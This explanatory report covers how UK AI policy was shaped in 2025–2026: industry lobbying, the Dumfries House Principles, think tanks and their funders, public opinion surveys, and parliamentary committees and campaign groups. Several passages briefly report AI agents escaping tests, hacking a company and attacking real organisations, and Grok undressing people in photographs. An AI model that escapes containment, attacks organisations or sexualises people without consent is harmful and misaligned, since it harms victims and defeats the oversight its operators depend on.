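A year later the government said it had completed about three quarters of the plan's actions. This was its own assessment, and some of those actions were easy to complete, such as publishing a strategy. A growth zone also counts as progress long before any data centre there is operating.

The recommendations that moved fastest mostly needed money or a ministerial decision. Those that needed new legislation took longer, and the one on copyright threatened another industry experienced at lobbying. Google had asked for more public computing power and looser copyright rules four months before the plan appeared. This doesn't show that Google was responsible for their inclusion, because universities and start-ups also wanted more computing power.

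Clifford was a useful choice because he knew what companies needed and could explain it to ministers, but the main objection was that the plan was likely to help the kind of company he invests in. The question Kyle asked may have mattered more than any conflict of interest. He asked how to make the most of AI's opportunities, and got a plan for growth that did not call for the binding law on frontier models Labour had promised at the election six months before. If a trade union leader or a safety researcher had written the plan, the recommendations would presumably have been different.

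Clifford's influence was limited once ministers stopped asking for his advice. In July 2026, when news leaked that Burnham might abolish DSIT, Clifford wrote on X that it "would be a big mistake", but Burnham abolished the department.

### Whom do the trade bodies speak for?

The main trade bodies sided with Clifford that week. techUK, whose members range from Google and Microsoft to small British software firms, wrote to Burnham jointly with the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies. They called the proposal "the wrong change at the wrong time", according to *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026). They wanted to keep a single department that understood technology and would argue for the industry in Cabinet.

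The trade bodies did not get their main request, though Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at Cabinet meetings and put the AI Taskforce close to himself. He seems to have planned the Cabinet-level minister before the letter became public, so the trade bodies probably can't take credit for that.

Not everyone in the industry agreed with them. Atif Syed, founder of the robotics company Wootzano, said DSIT needed "a serious overhaul" to help technology businesses on the ground. The letter said DSIT gave the sector clarity and pace, but large companies that met its ministers regularly may have seen more of this than founders waiting for grants.

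A department that champions technology is an easy thing for a trade body to ask for, because no member loses by it. Other subjects divide the members:

- **Staff:** American companies expanding in London bid up the salaries of the engineers whom British start-ups need, as Constantin reported.
- **Liability:** developers would like the businesses that use their models to answer for what goes wrong, while those businesses would like the developers to do so.
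- **Competition:** a start-up that relies on Google to reach its customers may want the CMA to be strict, and Google does not.
- **Safety rules:** a law that applied only to frontier models would cost most of techUK's members nothing, and might reassure their customers.

A trade body that has to keep all its members tends to ask for things they can agree on, such as public investment, clearer guidance and less paperwork. Ministers may therefore hear that "the technology sector" opposes a rule when only a few of its largest companies would have to follow it.

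General business groups, such as the Confederation of British Industry and the Federation of Small Businesses, have different concerns because they mostly represent companies that buy AI. Their members want tools that work and support when those tools fail. Some buyers also approach developers directly. City AM reported that bank bosses contacted Anthropic in April 2026 because they were worried about its latest models. A bank that might have to defend itself against those models has good reason to want them tested, regardless of the developer's view.

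### What did companies agree at Dumfries House?

*We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the King hosted about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, on 17 September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, organised the talks. Narayan attended, as did people from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies made no public commitments there.

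The King has no say over policy, and a royal official said beforehand that he would not offer his own views, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. But in his speech he warned of "existential dangers" if AI fell into the wrong hands and asked whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

The participants discussed whether they could agree on a set of principles, and Ditchley developed a text with them in confidential talks over the next 11 weeks. Ditchley published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, and the King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace for people who had worked on them. The Dumfries House Principles are separate from the AI safety principles that Burnham announced four days earlier.

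The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress that should serve people and the environment (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design under the principles, with humans accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles also describe caution at the frontier as common sense. Nobody should have unaccountable power over the technology, they state, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The text mentions "potential existential risks" (ABC News, 2026, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*).

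Few AI companies would openly disagree with the Dumfries House Principles. The principles do not say how safe a model must be before release, who decides, or what happens to a company that ignores them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim was not to prescribe a system of regulation. It does not say that the companies signed up to the text, only that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies were among those who contributed. Osborne welcomed the principles on OpenAI's behalf, but that does not commit the company to following them.

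The Seoul commitments of 2024 were voluntary too, but they asked each company to publish a safety policy, so anyone could check which companies had done so. The Dumfries House Principles include no obvious test like this. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, suggested that a test might involve saying who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring the system as it changes, and being ready to step in when something goes wrong.

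The meetings may still have been useful. Senior people from rival companies rarely meet a British minister together, and few of them decline an invitation from the King. The September gathering also gave the government a chance to press for AISI's continued access to unreleased models, which may have mattered more than the principles. The discussions were private, so outsiders can't tell what each company said about access or which companies strengthened or weakened the principles.

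### Is the government too close to the companies?

Critics often call this kind of relationship capture, meaning that public bodies start to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery if officials spend most of their time with companies and come to see problems as the companies do.

There is some evidence that AI companies influence policy. The government has preferred voluntary agreements to binding duties for frontier models, and two former senior ministers now work for companies that benefit from this. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the Competition and Markets Authority's chair, who they thought was not doing enough for growth, and made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in Britain, interim chair.

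AISI's choice of which risks to study may be another sign of company influence. In February 2025 the government renamed AISI and announced its memorandum with Anthropic on the same day. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, told Fortune (2025) that ministers seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. Companies may find it easier to cooperate on biological weapons, which none of them wants its products to help make, than on discrimination, where a finding could lead to lawsuits from customers. But ministers had their own reasons to concentrate on security, and AISI's research on dangerous capabilities has not been comfortable for the companies.

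Other evidence suggests that the companies have not captured the government, or at least not fully. Burnham ignored the industry over DSIT. The CMA imposed strategic market status on Google while Gurr was its interim chair. Parliament made companies liable for supplying tools that create fake intimate images, and in October the government sought powers to inspect AI companies.

Ministers' main defence is that they need the companies. Only the developers can show AISI a model before its release, and they know things about their systems that officials could not work out alone. It would be foolish to write technical rules without consulting them. Constantin reported that Reynolds has gone further, arguing that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed a law. That fear gives the companies influence, because ministers may drop an idea before any company has threatened to leave.

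The government's need for companies' expertise is a good reason to talk to them often, but a much weaker reason to keep the conversations private or let the companies judge their own products. Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of AI. The same is true of their policy advice, which ministers can only check if they also hear from experts who don't work for the companies.

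## What do think tanks and research institutes contribute, and who pays for them?

Much of the advice on AI that ministers get from outside the industry comes from think tanks and research institutes. Think tanks study policy and write mostly for officials, MPs and journalists, rather than trying to build public pressure as campaign groups do. Think tanks offer evidence that the government hasn't had time to collect, and proposals that officials can adapt.

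They also train people whom the government later hires. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) before she worked at OpenAI. When officials need an answer, they can ask a colleague who has spent years thinking about frontier models, even if they have long ignored papers on the subject.

Six organisations show the range of work and funding:

| Organisation | What it studies | Main funders | View on AI rules |
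|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | How data and AI affect people | The Nuffield Foundation, a charity with its own endowment | Wants a law and an independent regulator |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Extreme risks, including those from AI | Philanthropists | Wants incident reporting and emergency powers |
| GovAI | How to govern frontier AI | Philanthropists, mainly through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Leaves conclusions to individual researchers, many of whom favour safety rules for frontier AI companies |
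| Tony Blair Institute (TBI) | Economic growth and reform of the state | Larry Ellison's foundation and other donors; fees from governments | Wants to keep the sector-based approach and adopt AI quickly |
| Institute for Government | How well government works | The Gatsby Charitable Foundation | Concentrates on whether departments can carry out their plans |
| Alan Turing Institute | AI and data science | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes public money for research | Has no single view, though its researchers advise on policy |

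### Does anyone check whether the rules work?

The Ada Lovelace Institute mostly studies harms that AI already causes. In the December 2025 article *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) set out the institute's case for making AI "safe before sale". She argued that this would help get AI into use, because people avoid products they don't trust.

The institute's May 2026 report, *Measuring Up*, is about the safeguards the government already has. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, writes that policymakers have produced principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments for AI but have paid far less attention to whether they work. For example, a department might require officials to complete a risk assessment before buying an AI tool without finding out whether these assessments have stopped any bad purchases. The institute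 warned that public services could adopt AI faster than the government can evaluate it.

This complaint is useful because it applies to almost every proposal, including the institute's own. A new AI regulator would also need a way to show that it was preventing harm.

### What does the public want?

The most thorough evidence on public opinion comes from a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran jointly as part of a UKRI-funded project. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that the National Centre for Social Research invited 5,650 members of its panel, and 3,513 (62%) took part between 25 October and 24 November 2024. The centre had recruited the panel at random, which avoids a common weakness of online polls, whose volunteers tend to be comfortable with technology. Interviewers telephoned 222 people who did not use the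 internet or preferred to talk.

The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, so they could study these groups separately. They then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

| What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| What would make people more comfortable with AI | Laws and regulations, 72%; a way to appeal against AI decisions, 65%; information on how AI made a decision, 61% |
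| Whether the government or regulators should be able to stop a product that risks serious harm | 88% thought this important |
| Who should be most responsible for safe use | An independent regulator, 58%; the companies developing AI, 58% |
| AI making decisions that affect people's lives | 63% were uncomfortable |
| Explanations for AI decisions | 62% thought a decision should always come with one; 8% thought accuracy mattered more |
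| Public bodies sharing people's data with companies to train AI | 83% were concerned |
| Whether current decisions about AI reflect people's own views and values | 50% said no and 27% said yes |

The survey also asked about three other powers: monitoring the risks from AI systems, setting safety standards, and getting safety information from developers. More than 75% of respondents thought it very important that the government or regulators have such powers rather than leave safety to companies alone. Britain's regulators mostly lack these powers over frontier models.

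Survey respondents' views of AI depended on how it was used. Large majorities saw benefits in facial recognition for the police (91%) and in AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan (86%), but only 36% saw benefits in mental health chatbots. Concern about facial recognition was higher among Black people (57%) and Asian people (52%) than in the population as a whole (39%). Only 18% had heard that AI could help assess welfare claims, and 59% were concerned about this use when told about it. People over 55 were more inclined to trust a regulator with safety, while people under 45 were more inclined to trust the companies.

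Some of the survey's figures are less reliable than others. Two thirds of people said they had met harms such as false information, fraud or deepfakes at least a few times, but for each type of harm at least a fifth were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw. The survey also reached only 198 Black people, against a target of 380. The share who said laws would make them more comfortable rose ten points from 62% in the 2022–23 survey, but that survey questioned different people and left out Northern Ireland. The researchers call such comparisons indicative, so the rise is probably real but its exact size may differ.

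The 72% figure comes from a question that asked people to choose from a list of things that might reassure them, and none of the options involved a trade-off. It doesn't show how many want a general AI Act, would accept waiting longer for new products, or would change their vote over the issue. Some might be just as happy with better enforcement of existing laws.

The survey's sponsors drew different conclusions from its data, which fit both. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), Octavia Field Reid of the institute argued that the government's failure to legislate was "in direct contrast to public concerns". Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute thought the findings showed the importance of the government's earlier promise to pay for more AI expertise at existing regulators.

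### Have later polls changed the picture?

The two institutes do not appear to have repeated the full survey since, but the Ada Lovelace Institute published another poll in December 2025. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. This question is closer to a real policy than the one about comfort, though it still doesn't mention what the regulator would cost.

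Other organisations have found much the same. *UK Compass*, a study that divides the British public into six AI mindsets, reported that people who favour regulation are more likely to vote than people who don't. In September 2026 Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* described research for the Health Foundation, a charity, in which the public put accuracy and oversight of AI in healthcare ahead of faster adoption. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found worry rising in 2026. Since so many sponsors got similar answers, it seems unlikely that the Ada Lovelace Institute's results came from leading questions.

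Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that people's views on AI and its regulation depend partly on where they stand on two political scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. A minister who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to decide which groups to prioritise.

None of this polling has yet led to a law. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, pointed out that the December poll came out a day after the technology minister had in effect ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future. Ministers had already had the larger survey for more than eight months, so they knew roughly what the public thought and were giving more weight to something else.

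### Who works on extreme risks?

CLTR and GovAI concentrate on rarer and larger dangers, such as an AI-enabled attack on the power network or loss of control over an AI system. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm AI is doing now. The two goals compete for limited money and parliamentary time, but some of the remedies overlap. A regulator that could demand safety information and withdraw a dangerous product would be useful whether the danger was a biological weapon or a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

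In September 2025 CLTR published Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a report on how well prepared Britain was for a serious AI incident. It came out a year before AI agents breaking out of tests became front-page news. The report concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that existing safeguards rely heavily on companies' voluntary commitments.

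GovAI's work is more technical. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning examined the practical problem of how laws should define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations used in training. Kumar and Manning projected past growth in computing power forward and estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. If lawmakers instead set the threshold relative to the largest model so far, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year.

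That matters for Britain because Labour promised to regulate only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. If Parliament copied the EU's threshold, the law would soon cover many more companies. A moving threshold would keep the law narrow, but companies would find it harder to predict which of their models the law covered.

### Did the government adopt AI incident reporting?

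CLTR's proposal for AI incident reporting is a good example of how an idea moves from a think tank's paper towards government policy. Tommy Shaffer Shane wrote the paper, which CLTR published in June 2024, shortly before the general election. He took the idea from aviation and medicine, where people report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid repeating them. He told The Guardian that without a similar system for AI, the government was "blind to the incidents that are emerging from AI's use", as Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* reported.

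UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* lists the kinds of incident that CLTR thought DSIT could miss, including failures in public services, bias in general-purpose models, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. Suppose a hospital's AI tool misreads scans from one make of machine. The hospital might tell the MHRA, because the tool is a medical device. If a council used the same underlying model to summarise care records and it made similar mistakes, the council might have no regulator to tell, and nobody would connect the two cases.

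The paper recommended that the government report incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build a team in DSIT to monitor and investigate incidents. Shaffer Shane suggested starting with the most urgent gap and eventually collecting reports from all UK regulators. The reporting system would also help officials coordinate their response to a major incident and notice early signs of larger harms, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

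No government text appears to have adopted this system or credited the paper. DSIT, which was supposed to run it, no longer exists. The closest measures are the joint planning for incidents involving AI agents, which ministers announced in October 2026, and new powers in the cyber security bill. The planning covers one of CLTR's aims, a coordinated response to a major incident, but does not create a place to report a biased hiring tool or a harmful therapy chatbot.

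Even the overlap doesn't show that the government got the idea from CLTR. The EU's AI Act already included a duty to report serious incidents, and British operators of essential services have had to report serious cyber incidents since 2018. Ministers also had more urgent reasons to act in 2026. OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, AISI's tests had gone wrong, and MPs were complaining that the government might not hear about such incidents. CLTR may have helped make the idea familiar to officials, but the documents do not prove it.

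### What would count as proof of influence?

A document that quotes a think tank is much better evidence of influence than two similar documents published a few months apart. In February 2026, for example, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who is not a minister, circulated a one-page case for a general AI bill. Holmes (2026) quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's verdict that the current approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". He plainly used the institute's work, but he had introduced his own AI bill in 2023, so the institute gave him a new argument for something he already wanted.

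Writing a paper for the government is even weaker evidence of influence. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), a team from CLTR, a small charity, and a security research centre at the publicly funded Alan Turing Institute, wrote a joint briefing intended to inform the government's approach to AI risk. The briefing shows that the two organisations could work together, but not what the government did with their work.

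Some apparent successes are even harder to credit to anyone. *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024) summarised TBI's advice on a future AI bill, which included keeping the sector-based approach and the independence of what was then the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Ministers kept the sector-based approach, but it was already government policy. They later moved AISI closer to the Prime Minister, which most people would not describe as keeping it independent.

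Margetts worked on both that TBI report and the public attitudes survey. The field is small, and the same experts often appear in several organisations' publications, so reports that reach similar conclusions may not be fully independent of each other.

### What do the Tony Blair Institute and the Institute for Government add?

TBI, which the former Labour Prime Minister runs, is far larger than a normal British think tank because it also advises governments abroad. Its work on AI focuses mainly on how a country can use the technology to improve public services and grow faster. Its study of public attitudes with the polling company Ipsos found many of the same worries as the Ada Lovelace Institute had. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that, on several subjects, more people saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity.

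The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) treats these worries mainly as an obstacle to adoption. *What the UK thinks about AI* is about how to build enough public trust to speed adoption up. The Ada Lovelace Institute would start with the law and expect trust to follow. TBI's own findings give some support to the Ada Lovelace Institute's view. Even people who had good experiences with AI remained concerned about its effect on society, so more practice with chatbots is unlikely to settle those concerns by itself.

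The Institute for Government says little about how strict AI rules should be. It concentrates on whether the government could carry them out, which matters because a law that no department has the staff to enforce would not protect many people. Its best-known contribution in 2026 was Heloise Dunlop's case against breaking up DSIT. The institute's panel *How can government help deliver a globally competitive AI infrastructure* covered what ministers and civil servants need to do to meet their infrastructure goals. In its podcast *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, the journalist Alex Hern discussed how a prime minister could prepare for the next AI shock.

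### What happened to the Alan Turing Institute?

The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, opened in 2015 and has a £100 million funding agreement with the government's research funders. For most of its first decade it spread its money over many projects, in areas including health and the environment, but in 2025 the government decided it wanted a narrower focus.

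Staff at the Alan Turing Institute alleged that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had threatened to withdraw funding unless it did more defence research. Kyle wrote to the institute in July 2025 asking for changes. That month the Centre for British Progress, a think tank that favours faster growth, wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

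In August the Alan Turing Institute agreed to step up its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Its chair, Doug Gurr, was also interim chair of the CMA. Meanwhile a whistleblower complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, that the leadership had misused public funds and created a toxic workplace, according to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. Two long-standing professors and the chief technology officer had already left. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure on 4 September.

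Two weeks later, the minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that the institute had made progress but still needed to move further away from "a broad portfolio of projects", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

UKRI then commissioned an independent panel to review the institute. The panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence, but judged value for money and the fit with national priorities "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, better governance, and outside scientific advice. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan for independent assessment. By the end of November a further review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute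 making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

The new chief executive, George Williamson, has argued for British AI that no foreign supplier could cut off, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*. In October the institute advertised for a scientist to lead work on "sovereign language modelling" at a salary of up to £115,000, less than AISI offered for a job managing cyber research projects. The advert, on The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* page, still listed the environment and sustainability among the institute's missions, so the institute has either not finished narrowing its work or not updated its adverts.

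For AI rules, the main question is what happens to the institute's policy research. A mission focused on security and defence clearly has room for research on cyber attacks, but it's harder to see where a survey about appeals and welfare claims would fit.

### Did Larry Ellison's money shape the Tony Blair Institute's advice?

Larry Ellison co-founded the American database and cloud computing company Oracle. His foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) since 2021, according to Democracy for Sale's *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*. TBI has more than 900 staff in at least 45 countries. The New Statesman reported that its turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million, while the think tanks Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research had incomes of £4.3 million in 2023–24. The comparison exaggerates TBI's advantage in London, since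 much of its money pays for work in other countries, but the gap is still very large.

Oracle has a lot to gain from British policy. It has earned £1.1 billion from the UK public sector since the start of 2022, according to Lighthouse Reports (2025), which investigated TBI with Democracy for Sale. Their journalists interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff over four months. Most spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge their motives, but 29 is a large number of sources, and more than a dozen had worked on TBI's policy advice.

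The best-known episode concerns public data. In a conversation with Blair at a Dubai summit in February 2025, Ellison said countries should bring all their national data together for AI to use (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*). He also called Britain's data "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published a report on building a National Data Library. It described the country's data infrastructure as "fragmented and unfit for purpose", according to Agência Pública, a Brazilian outlet that worked on the same investigation.

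The timing is weak evidence that Ellison influenced the report. TBI had almost certainly started it before he spoke, because a think tank can't usually research and write a long report in two weeks. Labour had also already promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto. Ellison may have been repeating TBI's ideas, or both may have been repeating the common and accurate complaint that British public data is scattered over many systems.

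TBI maintains that it decides its own policies, whoever its donors are. That may be true, but a donor can still influence debate by paying for hundreds of people who already agree with him. Blair was enthusiastic about technology long before 2021, and Ellison's money let him say so on a much larger scale. People in Britain therefore hear far more about the benefits of joining up public data than they would if think tanks had similar budgets. Ministers should allow for this imbalance when TBI advises them on data or cloud computing, even if the advice is entirely sincere.

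### Do philanthropists exaggerate the risks of AI?

Critics make a similar charge against groups that work on extreme risks. GovAI's largest funder gives away money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. CLTR's donors have included a fund supported by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both men have worried about dangerous AI for years. In 2023 Politico reported that people connected to this small circle of donors had gained a good deal of influence over Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Critics fear that rich people's interest in hypothetical disasters takes attention away from discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions.

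As with Ellison, the donors' choice of whom to fund matters more than any instructions they might give. A researcher who thinks catastrophic risk is nonsense is unlikely to apply to GovAI or to get a grant from its main funder. When several groups with overlapping donors warn ministers about the same danger, ministers should not count each warning as independent evidence.

The donors' financial interests are more complicated than Ellison's. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, which would have to obey any law on frontier models. Strict rules could cost Anthropic money or help it by burdening smaller rivals. Oracle, by contrast, would clearly benefit if the government spent more on linking its data.

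CLTR describes itself as independent, and GovAI is an independent non-profit. But the best defence of their work is that others have since found evidence for some of it. AISI, which is publicly funded, has recorded AI agents attacking real organisations and models completing a simulated break-in without human help. These findings don't confirm every prediction about extinction, but they make it hard to argue that concern about dangerous AI exists only because billionaires pay for it.

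The clearest case of a funder changing an organisation's work involves the government, not Ellison or the philanthropists. A minister wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, staff reported a threat to its funding, and within weeks the institute had publicly agreed to do more of what he wanted. There is a respectable argument for this, since taxpayers fund the institute and ministers answer to Parliament for the money. But it also means that a publicly funded institute may be less likely to criticise the government. The Ada Lovelace Institute can be more critical because an endowed charity funds it.

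## How do Parliament and campaign groups put pressure on ministers?

Ministers can ignore a think tank's report more easily than they can ignore Parliament, where MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords) question them in public and record their answers. Much of this questioning happens in select committees, small cross-party groups that each investigate a subject and usually try to agree on a report. Campaign groups try to influence the same MPs and peers by giving them evidence, letters to sign and ideas for new laws.

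### What can a select committee do?

A committee chooses its own subject and invites anyone to send written evidence. It then questions witnesses in public and publishes its recommendations. By convention the government replies within two months, but it can reject the recommendations. A committee cannot change the law or give orders to a regulator or a company.

A Commons committee can formally summon people in Britain and demand documents from them. The House can declare anyone who refuses in contempt, but it has not fined anybody since 1666. It cannot compel people abroad, so Mark Zuckerberg could turn down repeated requests in 2018 to answer MPs' questions about Facebook. The heads of most frontier AI companies also live in the United States, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did send representatives to the Commons hearing on AI security in October 2026, probably because refusing would have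 looked worse.

Committees cannot compel ministers to attend either, but ministers nearly always do. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights soon after a trip to New Delhi, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

Hearings also give campaigners access they rarely get in Whitehall. In June 2026 MPs investigating data centres put three witnesses on one panel: a director of the trade body techUK, the head of the data centre company nLighten, and Oliver Hayes of the environmental charity Global Action Plan. The witness list in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026) shows that Hayes's charity had also sent joint written evidence with Friends of the Earth, the legal campaign group Foxglove and others. Anyone can read what each side told the committee, which is rarely true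 of a meeting with a minister.

### Which committees cover AI?

Most Commons committees oversee a single department, so the end of DSIT left no committee clearly responsible for AI. Chi Onwurah's committee has gone back to a narrower science remit, and Liam Byrne's committee oversees DBIST. Formally, neither oversees the Cabinet Office, which has AISI and the AI strategy, but both committees have questioned the people responsible for them.

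| Committee | Members | Recent work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne | MPs | Gaps in Britain's safeguards; AI security risks |
| Science and technology committee, chaired by Onwurah | MPs | AI agents that escaped a test; online misinformation |
| Environmental Audit Committee, chaired by Toby Perkins | MPs | The environmental effects of data centres |
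| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Six MPs and six peers | The case for a general AI law |
| Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by Lady Keeley | Peers | Large language models; AI and the creative industries |
| Lords Science and Technology Committee | Peers | Whether Britain has enough computing power for AI |
| Liaison Committee | Chairs of Commons committees | Questions to the Prime Minister |

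A committee chair can also speak out without waiting for a report, though ministers don't have to reply formally to one MP's opinion. On 4 December the technology committee's chair called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects internet traffic, according to PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

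Andy Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November produced more than most hearings do. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, four months after abolishing the one that had covered digital policy and technology. He had also asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Most of AISI's advice to ministers is private, so publishing the letter helped people outside government. The MPs were only partly responsible for these results, since Burnham knew the date in advance and had probably made the decisions before the hearing.

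### Does the government do what committees recommend?

The government often accepts recommendations it was already planning to act on and rejects the rest. A rejected recommendation can still matter later, as one on chatbots did.

In a July 2025 report on online misinformation, Onwurah's committee asked for legislation to bring generative AI services clearly under online safety law. The government refused that October, replying that the Online Safety Act already covered AI-generated content, although Ofcom had told the committee that the legal position was not entirely clear. Within three months, Grok was editing photographs to undress people, and Ofcom had to explain that the Act did not cover some chatbots at all. It took this scandal to get ministers to act, and in April 2026 Parliament gave them the power to close the gap.

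The two largest sets of recommendations in 2026 have had a mixed reception so far:

- **The Joint Committee on Human Rights** asked in September for a general AI bill and a new system of oversight, as The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reported. Ministers have promised neither.
- **Byrne's committee** listed ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*. The government has sought powers to inspect AI companies, which would help with some of them. But Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposes making companies submit models for testing before release.

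Committee reports also help MPs who have no specialist staff. When the Commons first debated the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 6 January 2026, the official record listed a Business and Trade Committee report on economic security as a relevant document (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). An MP preparing a speech for the debate could take facts and arguments from the report.

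### Why has Lord Holmes's AI bill not become law?

A private member's bill is one that an MP or peer who isn't a minister introduces. Lord Holmes introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. Its main proposals were:

- an AI Authority, which would check that existing regulators were dealing with AI and look for gaps between them
- a legal basis for principles much like those in the government's white paper
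- a responsible AI officer in businesses that develop or use AI
- a duty on anyone training AI to tell the Authority whose data they had used, and to have permission for it
- clear labels and warnings for customers of AI products

Ofcom, the FCA and the other regulators would have kept their responsibilities, and the Authority would mostly have coordinated them, so the proposal was less radical than its opponents sometimes suggested.

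The Lords passed the bill in May 2024. Rishi Sunak called a general election less than two weeks later, which ended every bill that Parliament had not yet passed. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it ran out of time when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026. In a Lords debate that June, he was still asking for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", according to Westminster Brief.

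The bill would probably have failed even without the election. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally leaves only 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills. MPs who do well in a ballot get the best slots. A bill from the Lords needs an MP to adopt it and then joins the queue behind theirs. One controversial bill can use up a whole day, and if MPs haven't reached a bill by the end of Friday's business, a single MP can block it by shouting "object". Time is also short in the Lords, which had five private members' bills scheduled for a single Friday in September, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026).

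A new regulator also costs money, and the Commons cannot approve significant new spending unless a minister proposes it. The government can therefore stop a bill like this one without voting against it. The private members' bills that do pass tend to be short, cheap and acceptable to ministers.

### How does ControlAI recruit MPs and peers?

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *Superintelligent AI* compares the risk of extinction from AI with that from nuclear war. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the group's founder, Miotti (2026), urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

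ControlAI's staff write to MPs and peers, most of whom they have never met, and ask for a meeting. They explain the risks of AI, answer questions, and ask the politician to support a public statement. One staff member, Leticia García Martínez, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British politicians since late 2024, and that few of them knew much about the subject. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

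The statement they signed calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a ban. Labour made that promise at the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting party policy. The 100 signatories therefore don't necessarily all support a ban.

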